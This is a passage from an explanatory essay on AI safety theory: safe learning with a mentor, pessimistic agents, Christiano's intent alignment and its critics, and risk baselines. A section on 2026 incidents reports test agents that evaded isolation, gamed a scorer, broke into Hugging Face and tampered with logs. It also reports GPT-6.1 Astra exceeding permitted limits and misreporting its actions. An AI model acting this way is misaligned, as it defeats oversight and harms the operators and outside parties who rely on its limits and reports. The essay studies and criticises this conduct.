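Asking 10,000 well-placed questions would solve this particular problem, but there would still be a harder one with more stretches. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any method whose rate of asking falls to zero as the number of steps grows, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case.

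The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. For example, a doctor might give an adult dose to patients above a certain weight and a child's dose to everyone else. If she gives the adult dose to a patient of 40 kilograms, the agent can infer that every heavier patient should get it too. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow the possible range for the cut-off to about a thousandth of its original width. After that, the agent can make mistakes only with patients very close to the cut-off. Local generalisation means those mistakes do little harm, because a dose that is right just above the cut-off is nearly right just below it.

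The agent has to know in advance the set of policies the mentor might be following, but not which one is the mentor's. That set has to be learnable, which limits how many different patterns of answers it can produce. Plaut and colleagues' method mostly follows the policies that best match the mentor's past answers. It asks for help when a situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the proposed action. As the number of steps grows, the rate of asking goes to zero, and so does the total extra risk compared with the mentor, not just the average per step. This is possible because an agent with more steps ahead of it uses a stricter standard of familiarity, so it asks more questions altogether, though fewer per step.

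#### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations. In real life, a bad choice can lead the agent into worse situations than the mentor would have met. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to cover this and requires the agent to earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster.

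Their "Heaven or Hell" problem resembles the two buttons: one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Under the guarantee that Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied, an agent that chose Hell would count as optimal from then on, since nothing it did there would make any difference. The 2025 paper instead starts the agent and the mentor from the same point and lets each one's own actions determine what happens to it. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent gets one full point less reward than the mentor on every later step.

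The agent's average shortfall per step still goes to zero, and so does how often it asks the mentor for help. If the mentor avoids Hell, the chance that the agent falls into it early must also go to zero, because an early fall would lose nearly all the available reward.

The drawback is that the agent must ask a very large number of questions. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions over *T* decisions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten numbers and a million decisions, and ignoring constant factors, the agent would ask about 530,000 questions and decide fewer than half the cases by itself. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent can judge perfectly how far a new situation is from the familiar ones, which nobody knows how to do. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

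### An agent that expects the worst

An agent could instead assume that anything new might be fatal. Cohen and Hutter designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It assigns a probability to each of many world models, which are mathematical descriptions of how its actions affect the world. If its pessimism is set to 95 per cent, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds 95 per cent. It then finds the worst result that any of these models predicts for each plan, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. It lets the mentor act instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan might end with no reward.

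A simple proof shows that this works. For any event that has never happened, such as the ignition of the atmosphere, there is a world model that agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until then, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. As long as the agent considers this second model, any action that causes the event has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent will do something else or defer to the mentor.

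Let β be the level of pessimism and *q* the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start. Cohen and Hutter's bound then comes to

P(the agent never causes the event for the first time) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ = (1 − β)/q

Suppose the twin starts with a probability of one in a million. To bring δ down to 1 per cent, the agent has to consider models that cover all but a hundred-millionth of the probability. That is extreme pessimism, but designers can reduce how much is needed by letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent has already ruled out many false models when it takes over.

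The twin is like the hypothesis that an experiment is deadly only above an energy nobody has tried. An ordinary reasoner might ignore that hypothesis if its probability were one in a million, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent would base its decision on it. The bound applies even if nobody describes the disaster beforehand or recognises it when it happens.

The agent can do more than imitate its mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads always gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more often. But the theorem protects against all sufficiently likely twins, and every unprecedented event has one, good or bad. Unless the mentor produced it, the first cure for a disease would be just as forbidden as the first burning of the atmosphere.

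The result holds only if the true world is among the agent's models and a program of limited complexity can tell from the agent's history whether the event has occurred. The probabilities of all the models add up to 1, so most twins must have extremely small probabilities, and a fixed level of pessimism will leave some of them out. The agent might therefore fail to avoid a disaster with a very complicated description. It also can't be built except in very simple worlds, because nobody could do the calculations. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

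### When the mentor doesn't know either

These results answer part of Christiano's argument. An agent can start without knowing which actions are fatal and still avoid them almost as well as a mentor does, but the mentor may not know enough physics or ethics either.

Suppose the mentor in the experiment case is a physicist who doesn't know about the deadly mechanism and would run the experiment. The agent asks her, she says yes, and everyone dies. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because the agent did as well as its mentor. They write that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if no such mentor exists. This is sensible for surgery or driving, where people can look at a mentor's record, but they can't tell which physicist would avoid a danger that nobody knows about.

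Local generalisation may fail here as well. If an experiment is harmless at one energy and deadly at a slightly higher one, two very similar experiments have very different risks. The 2025 paper gives a medical example, in which a spot on an X-ray might be much more dangerous if it is larger than 3 millimetres. A good way of comparing X-rays would then treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as quite different, and a doctor who knows about the threshold can insist on this. But nobody knows that the experiment has a threshold, so the agent may treat the deadly version as familiar and not ask about it.

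The pessimistic agent is safer if the mentor has to carry out new actions herself. A physicist might never build a certain machine because she could not have thought of it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated that a mentor would never carry them out, although she would not recognise the danger if she saw them. So an agent that learns from what the mentor does has some protection against dangers she doesn't understand. Most of that protection disappears if the agent designs the machine and the mentor only has to approve it.

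In the simulation case, a mentor who sees no suffering has no reason to object. If researchers have already run simulations that suffer, the event is no longer unprecedented, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't rule out the agent running millions more. If nobody has, the theorem might apply even without a theory of consciousness, provided that some program of limited complexity could detect the suffering in the agent's history. But it might not apply if the agent simulated people as part of its own thinking, because the theorem restricts the agent's actions, and predicting what people would do next need not count as an action.

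One advantage of the mentor framework is that when moral theories conflict, the agent doesn't need to find out which is true. The agent never sees its payoffs, so Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds for every measure of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. But the mentor has to act well according to the true theory, and as Williams argued, whole societies have failed to do that.

### Whether an AI can recognise an irreversible decision

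A mentor is most valuable when the agent knows which decisions to bring to her. In the 2018 thread, Christiano expected that an agent could identify most of these decisions using simple arguments about irreversibility and resource use, as with his binding agreement. He thought his critics imagined an AI that was brilliant in some ways but implausibly stupid in others, and worse than the machine-learning systems of the time at predicting which choices people would consider potentially catastrophic.

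Wei Dai thought an AI could plausibly be this uneven. Christiano's training method relies on people to break tasks into small pieces and on a machine to learn from the results, and a weakness in either part would make the AI stupid in the areas it affected.

Wei Dai raised a deeper objection in a later discussion with Rohin Shah. Shah expected that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values. Wei Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions had a high impact before it knew those values. He argued that even "reversible" depends on them, because when people say they can reverse an action, they mean they can undo its effect on what they care about, not every consequence.

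Nobody can unburn a log, but people treat lighting a fire as a minor decision because they can get another log and don't mind which one they have. The simulation case shows the opposite problem. The AI can save the state of its computer, run the simulation, and then restore every bit. Few actions are physically easier to reverse, yet if the simulated people suffered, nothing the AI does afterwards can change that. An AI that checked only whether it could restore the earlier state would approve the simulation.

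Wei Dai is therefore right that irreversibility presupposes values, but in many cases almost any values are enough. Killing everyone is irreversible and important on nearly every view of what matters, so an AI that suspects an experiment of being deadly doesn't need philosophy to see that it should ask first. But it may not have that suspicion, which depends on knowing physics. Christiano's other criterion, the use of resources, might even flag the simulation case, since millions of detailed simulations would need enormous computing power, though it would miss a few short simulations.

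An AI that is unsure about values could check an action against all the values it thinks people might have, and ask first if the action would be irreversible and important under any of them. Wei Dai thought that avoiding such actions would work only if the AI had little uncertainty about values. If it considered a wide range of possible values, it would find objections to whatever it might do. On some views, a farmer who ploughs a field kills a vast number of insects whose lives matter. Doing nothing would also be objectionable on some views, for example if it left existing digital minds in servitude.

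An AI that had to refuse every doubtful action would be paralysed if it found too many actions doubtful, but one that could ask its mentor would lose only time. Since a needless question usually does much less harm than a catastrophe, even a crude test can be useful, and Christiano needs only a crude test for the decisions on his list. But no such test helps if the mentor gives the wrong answer. In the simulation case, an AI might correctly notice that it was about to do something momentous, ask, and hear that there was nothing to worry about.

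### The cost of refusing what nobody understands

A mentor who doesn't understand a plan could reject it. Christiano describes the difficulty with this in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no one can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such plans, he says, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

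People can reasonably learn about a bridge or a battery by approving the plan and seeing what happens, because they can usually repair a failure or at least build the next one differently. They shouldn't learn this way about an accelerator that might destroy the Earth. They could give up less by refusing only the plans that might do irreversible damage, but if they can't understand a plan, they may not be able to tell whether it might do such damage. The AI could tell them, but they would then have to trust its judgement about something they couldn't check.

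The loss is permanent only if people never understand the plan. They might later learn enough physics to follow it, and Christiano's own training method is meant to help them evaluate such plans.

Rivals make such plans, like risky experiments, harder to refuse. Christiano says in the interview that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem with AI. But he then guesses that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it became practical.

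## Intent alignment: a claim about what the AI is trying to do

If neither an AI nor its mentor knows that an action is fatal, nobody can promise that the AI won't take it. Its makers might still be able to promise that it would never take a fatal action on purpose. Christiano built his definition of alignment on this weaker claim. In an April 2018 post, he defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By his 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he was calling this property intent alignment.

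### Apples and oranges

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without knowing that their employer would mind. They might even build a badly motivated AI while trying to build a good one. None of these mistakes makes the assistant misaligned, because Christiano uses the word "aligned" to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning everything about their employer would help the assistant do the job better without making them more aligned.

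Suppose an AI goes to the shop to buy apples for its operator because it thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Whether the AI is trying to do what she wants depends on how one reads the phrase. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), what she wants is oranges, and the AI isn't trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the AI is trying to do what she wants, whatever that turns out to be, and is just mistaken about which fruit she prefers. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading. If she complains, an AI that is trying to do what she wants in this sense goes back for oranges, while one that just wants to buy apples doesn't.

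On this reading, an ignorant AI can be aligned. Perfect alignment *de re* would require an AI to know everything its operator wants and everything its actions might lead to, which is as demanding as perfect safety.

An aligned AI would also try to find out what its operator prefers. Before buying the fruit, it should consider how much she cares, how confident it is in its guess, and how much asking would annoy her. It can get this wrong too, for example by not asking because it wrongly thinks it shouldn't interrupt her.

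Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise. He thinks it is a mistake to equate what an AI is trying to achieve with what its training rewarded, since evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many people don't want any. "What the operator wants" is even less precise. He uses the phrase to mean some idealised version of her preferences, which he can't define exactly, rather than just what she would say at the moment.

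### The two cases as honest mistakes

The AI in the experiment case is aligned, because it wants to give people the knowledge they asked for and doesn't know that the experiment will kill them. The AI in the simulation case is aligned too. Christiano told Wei Dai that an AI which fails to notice that mindcrime is a problem is trying to do what its operator wants but makes a moral error. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone while it is still too weak to do so openly. That AI is misaligned. It keeps its plan secret because it knows that its operator doesn't want to die.

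Christiano accepted that an AI trying to help could technically make a mistake and kill everyone, even in secret. He thought any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow this. So the claim that an AI is aligned doesn't rule out either catastrophe, and he didn't intend it to.

If "aligned" meant that running the AI leads to good long-term outcomes, alignment research would include nearly all research on preventing human extinction, including the fundamental physics that Christiano wanted to exclude. He wanted a term for a smaller problem that one group of researchers could work on with related methods. Wei Dai preferred to include any problem that AI makes much worse or that AI design could help solve. Unknown physics might well qualify under Dai's definition, because an AGI could build machines that create conditions nobody has studied.

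### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah commented that Christiano had found a new way to divide the whole task. Researchers had usually assumed they would first define the behaviour they wanted, for example with a formula that scores outcomes, and then build a system to achieve the best score. Shah would first make the AI try to help, which he called motivation, and then make it good enough to succeed, which he called competence.

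He preferred this division partly because people already seem to manage the first half. He could imagine someone sincerely trying to help him, but not someone who knew how to derive the best possible behaviour from his goals. The division also allows for an AI that asks questions as it works. He also expected errors to do less harm. A powerful system that maximises a slightly wrong formula may sacrifice whatever the formula leaves out, whereas a slightly incompetent helper would probably cause only small problems.

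Shah concluded that most of the urgent difficulty is in motivation, because a well-motivated AI is much less likely to cause human extinction. The experiment case is an exception, but it doesn't refute a claim about what is likely. It is less clear whether the claim holds as AIs improve, because a more capable helper should make fewer mistakes, but each one could do more damage.

Wei Dai objected that engineers can't always solve motivation and competence separately. Suppose they solve motivation by building a perfect imitation of a kind person, then make it more competent by giving it access to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that causes the oracle to pursue a destructive goal. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation never wanted a disaster. When Wei Dai asked about the imitation and the oracle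 together, Shah replied that they had no single motivation, but that if he had to classify the failure, he would call it one of motivation. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. An AI can therefore be aligned in some situations and not in others, so a claim that it is aligned should specify which situations it covers.

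### Problems outside the definition

Wei Dai objected mainly that the narrow definition makes some crucial problems look unimportant. An aligned AI might sincerely want to help and still give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, invent entertainments they can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AIs might deliberately manipulate people's values. None of these counts as a failure of intent alignment unless the AI means to do harm, so a researcher who reads that alignment is the urgent problem may ignore them.

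Christiano replied that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most. He regretted having written in the post that the excluded problems were much less urgent, and said it wasn't obvious that alignment should take priority over them. He still wanted to keep the problems separate so that people could compare them. His later interview with Filan supports this. He said that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, but that among the other risks of the transition to AI, he was most scared that humanity's thinking about what it wants would go wrong. He asked, "Are we happy with the people we become?" If not, those people may not notice, because they will be content with their new values.

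Shah also defended the order of priorities by saying he hoped people could handle the corruption of values socially, by agreeing to be cautious about dangerous technologies. Wei Dai asked why the same hope wouldn't make alignment less urgent too, since people could agree to delay AI until they had solved alignment. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on rules for something that hasn't started than to interrupt AI development, which is already under way. This distinction is reasonable, but it gets weaker each year as people rely on AI for more of their thinking.

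Some of the dispute was just about the word "alignment", which MIRI had used for the whole task of making advanced AI turn out well. Wei Dai feared that when Christiano wrote that people favoured his approach to alignment, readers would think the approach was meant to solve far more than Christiano intended. Christiano accepted that he should explain what his research did and didn't aim to achieve.

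### Where a mistake ends and misalignment begins

In Wei Dai's version of the simulation case, the AI never infers that its user objects to mindcrime. If this AI is aligned, he asked, how large would an error have to be before we stopped saying that the AI was trying to do what the user wants?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, later made this harder to answer by describing an AI that maximises "whatever the user truly wants". Such an AI is aligned by definition, and everything bad it does is an innocent mistake. She pointed out that it could still do anything at all unless someone restricts its initial beliefs. For example, it might start out completely certain that its user wants the world filled with paperclips, and take all the user's protests for jokes. It would have the right aim *de dicto*, but it would behave just like an AI that simply wants paperclips.

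Shah thought people who knew all the details of an AI could usually tell whether it was aligned, though some cases would remain unclear. Kosoy asked him about an AI that infers goals from people's behaviour but gets them entirely wrong because its assumptions about how people behave are so poor. Shah said this AI, as she described it, was not aligned.

One way to distinguish a mistaken AI from a misaligned one is to ask what would correct it. The AI that bought apples changes its behaviour when the operator says she wants oranges, so it was mistaken about what she wanted. No evidence would ever correct the paperclip AI, so its false belief functions as a goal. By this test, the AI in the simulation case is aligned if it would stop once people told it about the suffering. But passing the test offers little reassurance when nobody knows enough to correct the AI.

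#### Alignment with unlimited computation

Christiano had another objection to Wei Dai's "X% aligned" measure, which scores an AI by what it would achieve with infinite computing power. He pointed out that an AI could score well by running extremely detailed copies of human brains very fast, which is quite unlike the methods he thought promising. Wei Dai asked why that was a problem, since such an AI would also fit Christiano's own definition. Wei Dai added that one could define alignment without regard to competition or limited computing power, and use a term such as "feasibly aligned" for AIs that face both.

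Christiano was willing to call the ideal property "asymptotic alignment", but he wanted to keep plain "aligned" for AIs as they run in practice. He also proposed giving the ideal AI perfect information about its operator and judging its decisions by her preferences. That removes its ignorance of the operator as well as its lack of computing power. This definition would describe what a good AI approaches as its limitations disappear. But nobody will run an AI without limitations, and the experiment and simulation cases depend on those limitations.

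### Alignment and corrigibility

Alignment and corrigibility usually go together, because most people want to be able to correct their AI, and an AI that is trying to do what they want should let them. But an AI could have one without the other. Suppose an operator orders her AI to stop a project, and the AI is convinced she would change her mind if she thought about it for longer. A corrigible AI would stop, but one that is trying to satisfy her idealised preferences might carry on, unless it recognises that she would also want it to obey the order. Conversely, an AI that cares only about paperclips would be a poor assistant, but it could still be corrigible if it always accepted correction and never sought power.

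Corrigibility helps more than good intentions when the operator notices an error that the AI doesn't. In the simulation case, an operator who suspected that the simulated people were suffering could switch the machine off. In the experiment case, neither property helps, because the AI and its operator both think the experiment is safe.

### Seven hard cases

The commenter zhukeepa, who raised the matter of momentous decisions in the April thread, thought that an AI trying to do the right thing will by default be catastrophic if it isn't good enough at working out what is right, even if it is corrigible. He called this ability metaphilosophical competence, meaning both skill in philosophy and good reasoning in general. Christiano replied that physics, history and an understanding of people matter too. He also thought that simple arguments about irreversibility would flag most of the dangerous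 decisions, but Wei Dai disputed this.

Christiano was also optimistic because he expected safety problems to be easier to solve when they come from an AI being less capable than its designers hoped than when they come from greater capability. He reasoned that researchers can observe weak systems making mistakes and learn from them. They can learn this way from an AI that misunderstands an email, but much less from errors in moral philosophy, which people may not recognise.

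Rob Bensinger wanted a definition between these two. He agreed that it shouldn't cover disagreements between people about values. But he argued that if developers get alignment right, a moral error by their own standards shouldn't automatically cause a catastrophe. For example, if they wrongly assumed that simulated people can't suffer, an AI aligned in his sense would still keep well away from simulations that might be people. Otherwise, he thought, one could call an AI aligned and ignore how accident-prone it was just because a foolish developer started the accident. He accepted that his definition makes alignment harder to achieve, especially where failures are hard to foresee.

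To find out what such a definition covers, Christiano asked Bensinger about seven cases:

1. The AI misses a chance for acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other. The chance disappears once the AI becomes too powerful.
2. The AI can't work out how to merge its goals with a rival's in a fair compromise, so it refuses to try. The lack of a deal makes it inefficient, and competitors overtake it.
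3. The AI knows that it is unsure how to make such a deal, but makes a binding one anyway because of competitive pressure. People eventually recognise that the terms were poor.
4. Morality requires people to develop as fast as possible. The AI misses this surprising argument, and half the value of the universe is lost.
5. Under competitive pressure, the AI runs simulations that contain a catastrophic amount of suffering.
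6. The AI has to decide how hard to fight for its operator's values, and accepts a risk of extinction that she would reject on reflection.
7. Someone credibly threatens to blow up the world unless the AI gives them something. It gives in, and people later regard this as a mistake.

Christiano would call none of these a failure of alignment. He argued that people will face such problems whether or not they build an AI. A human government, for example, could also give in to blackmail. An AI may solve many of these problems, but that doesn't make them alignment problems, just as open questions in mathematics aren't alignment problems because an AI may settle them. But if an AI took control of the world away from people and then never resolved these problems, he thought that would probably be a failure of alignment.

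zhukeepa answered that he had classed all seven as alignment failures. He expected that an AI trying to do the right thing would, by default, make some mistake of this sort.

Bensinger's definition seems to cover only some of the cases on the list. It concerns anything terrible by the operator's explicit or implicit preferences, so it clearly covers the suffering in the simulations, but it may not cover a binding deal that is merely worse than it could have been. The lost half of the universe is harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about whether losing a possible good is as bad as causing a harm. In case 6, nothing terrible happens if the gamble pays off, yet the AI made the same decision as one whose gamble ended in extinction. The two AIs differ under a definition based on results, but not under one based on motives.

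Wei Dai's measure does badly on the first case. An AI with infinite computing power would presumably be too powerful for the trade from the start, so we couldn't infer from its score whether a weaker AI would have taken the chance in time.

Christiano's definition handles the seven cases most consistently because it puts all of them outside alignment. People who use it still need another way to talk about how likely an aligned AI is to run the simulations.

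### The agents that broke into other systems in 2026

In 2018, an AI that knew what its operator wanted and secretly did something else was hypothetical. Since then, several AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have entered outside systems without permission. In the best documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, in July 2026.

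In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported what they learned about the Hugging Face incident during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research nonprofit, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate and offline. But ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

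Ignorance explains very little of this. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. An agent that tries to alter a record of its actions presumably expects someone to object to them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system.

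*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer that uses METR's data, counts at least twenty transcripts in which an agent considered whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking. Three agents wondered whether to warn a human, and METR found no evidence that any agent tried. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to participate. Twenty is a small share of 1,200, so most of the agents may never have asked the question. But the one that refused shows that an agent in that position could recognise the problem.

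A more charitable explanation is that the agents thought OpenAI wanted a high score. They were taking a hacking test, and an agent might have supposed that fooling the scorer was part of the test. That would be a mistake about what the operator wanted, like buying apples. This explanation might be true of some agents, but it doesn't fit well with the attempts to tamper with logs.

The test set-up was also at fault. Mother Jones reports that some of the problems were impossible, so an agent could pass them only by cheating. The isolation had gaps, and OpenAI admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signs of misbehaviour. These failures explain how the agents got out and perhaps why they tried to, but they don't make the agents aligned. If training on such problems taught the agents to pursue points regardless of the consequences, then OpenAI made them misaligned by accident, and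 on Christiano's definition they are as misaligned as if it had done so deliberately.

Firm conclusions about the agents' motives would be rash. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted the investigators to one week of a two-month episode. The investigators also relied on AI, including a model that had taken part in the hacking, to read most of the material. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. Mother Jones reports that the investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

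#### The shelved model

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, which OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour. An AI that has lost track of its own work can also give an inaccurate report, and news stories about internal tests don't include enough detail to tell how often that happened.

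The UK's AI Security Institute found clearer evidence in tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of test runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted limits but went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some runs, the testers had told it that anything not on their list was out of bounds. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. If so, it might have been right that the attacks were harmless, but it still disregarded its instructions.

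The agents in these incidents could have behaved better without knowing any undiscovered physics or settling any deep moral question. In most cases, they only needed to respect a limit that they knew about or could have asked about. So even intent alignment, which Christiano offered as a modest alternative to perfect safety, is a demanding standard for current AI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI has written that it doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

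If a developer could show that an AI was intent aligned, its users would therefore know that it was much less likely to plot or cover things up, though it might still run the deadly experiment. But intent alignment is difficult to show. OpenAI plans to find out what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and to train the model with rewards for correct behaviour. Whoever gives the rewards must be able to distinguish an honest report from one that only looks honest, or the training will reward both.

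## Comparative and numerical claims

Christiano preferred comparative or numerical claims about risk to the claim that an AI is "not perfectly safe". A comparison is easier to make because people don't need to know either risk exactly, but they have to choose what to compare the AI with. A numerical claim doesn't depend on that choice, but it needs evidence, which is hard to get for an event that has never happened.

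### Safer than what?

Wei Dai chose a human assistant and expected an AI with a poor model of its user to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a person would. Christiano doubted that a human-level AI would understand people worse than people do. He expected the AI's understanding to depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and on what the model uses that capacity for.

One could instead compare the AI with a competitor's product, with an AI built using another technique, or with how people did the same work before AI. The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. Suppose a laboratory uses an AI to run experiments on dangerous viruses, and a virus escapes in one of every 100,000 experiments.

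| Compared with | Rate of escapes there | The laboratory's AI is |
|---|---|---|
| A human technician | 1 in 50,000 experiments | half as dangerous |
| A competitor's AI | 1 in 20,000 experiments | a fifth as dangerous |
| An AI that asks before every unfamiliar step | 1 in 1,000,000 experiments | ten times as dangerous |
| The laboratory before it had AI | 0.002 a year | fifty times as dangerous |

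The last row differs so much from the first because the AI works faster. Technicians ran 100 experiments a year, so a virus would have escaped about once in 500 years. The AI runs 10,000 a year, so one will escape about once in ten years, even though the AI is less likely than the technicians to let a virus escape in any one experiment. All four verdicts are true, and a company could advertise whichever it preferred, but none of them establishes whether an escape every ten years is acceptable.

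*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that AI developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Developers call the difference from the baseline "marginal risk".

A company's previous model is a poor baseline for judging the risk of its next one. If each new model may be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the risk after 25 releases can be almost eleven times what it was, even though every release followed the rule. Ziosi and her co-authors warn of this kind of "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a slippery slope, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't then be recalled. European transport regulators instead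 require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so the risk per journey can't rise, though the total risk can still grow if people travel more.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies take into account the risk they expect from their rivals' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks.

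Christiano's own suggestion, comparing one technique with another, is the most useful one for a researcher deciding what to work on. She can sometimes make the comparison without measuring anything. For example, one of two copies of the same AI might need a technician's approval for every action. If the technician can only block actions, and blocking one is never dangerous, the supervised copy can't be more dangerous than the other. But the researcher still wouldn't know whether either copy was safe enough to use.

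### When people share the ignorance

In the experiment case, a human physicist who knew as much as the AI would have run the same experiment. The AI is therefore no more dangerous than a person by Wei Dai's standard, even though the experiment kills everyone. The AI also passes in Christiano's version of the simulation case, where it understands consciousness no better than people do. It probably fails in Wei Dai's version, because a human assistant would have been more likely to realise that the user objects to mindcrime, or at least to ask. Comparing an AI with people can therefore identify one that knows less than they do, but not one that is missing the same facts.

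An AI that is as ignorant as a person may still do more damage. Someone who wrongly believed that simulated people can't suffer could do little harm by hand, while an AI could run millions of simulations. People also make different mistakes from one another. If a thousand physicists each had to decide whether to run the deadly experiment, one of them might have an unusual worry and raise the alarm. A thousand copies of one AI would be more likely to agree, though they don't always. At least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but its refusal didn't stop the others.

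In the experiment case, it is unclear how much risk the AI adds compared with a world without AI. If physicists would have run the experiment the following year anyway, the AI has only brought the disaster forward, but if they could never have designed the machine, the AI is responsible for the whole risk. In the simulation case, people could not have run the simulations without AI, so the baseline is zero and all the suffering is extra. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate a baseline for crimes such as hacking, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers, before estimating how much language models add. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no such baseline.

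### Tolerable risk

Engineers define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. An engineer can therefore call a bridge safe while acknowledging some risk that it will collapse.

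Some industries express the limit as a number. Ziosi and colleagues report that the US aviation limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites American targets of fewer than 10⁻⁵ aircraft fatalities per hour and damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The two aviation figures differ by a factor of 10,000 but are compatible, because people can die in an aircraft that could still have landed, for example through a pilot's mistake.

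A risk figure for an AGI is of little use until somebody says whether it applies to an hour, a task, a copy or all the copies together. Suppose that airliners fly a total of 50 million hours a year and fail at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour. They would average about one failure every 20 years. A million copies of an AGI running continuously would work almost 9 billion hours a year. If each copy caused catastrophes at the same hourly rate, the expected number would be about nine a year, although the first might kill everyone.

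An aircraft accident also kills hundreds of people at most. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for giving AI systems a "risk budget", accounts for severity by defining risk as the expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. On this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is as bad as certainly killing 8,000. Many people would find the chance of killing everyone worse, because extinction would also prevent every future generation.

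Guide 51 handles the experiment case better than the simulation case. If somebody later discovered the deadly mechanism, everyone would agree that the experiment had never been safe. The simulation case looks different because the definition depends on what people count as harm and what they currently tolerate. If they don't think simulated minds can suffer, they will count the harm as zero, so the risk will be zero however many simulations the AI runs.

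### How many tests a number needs

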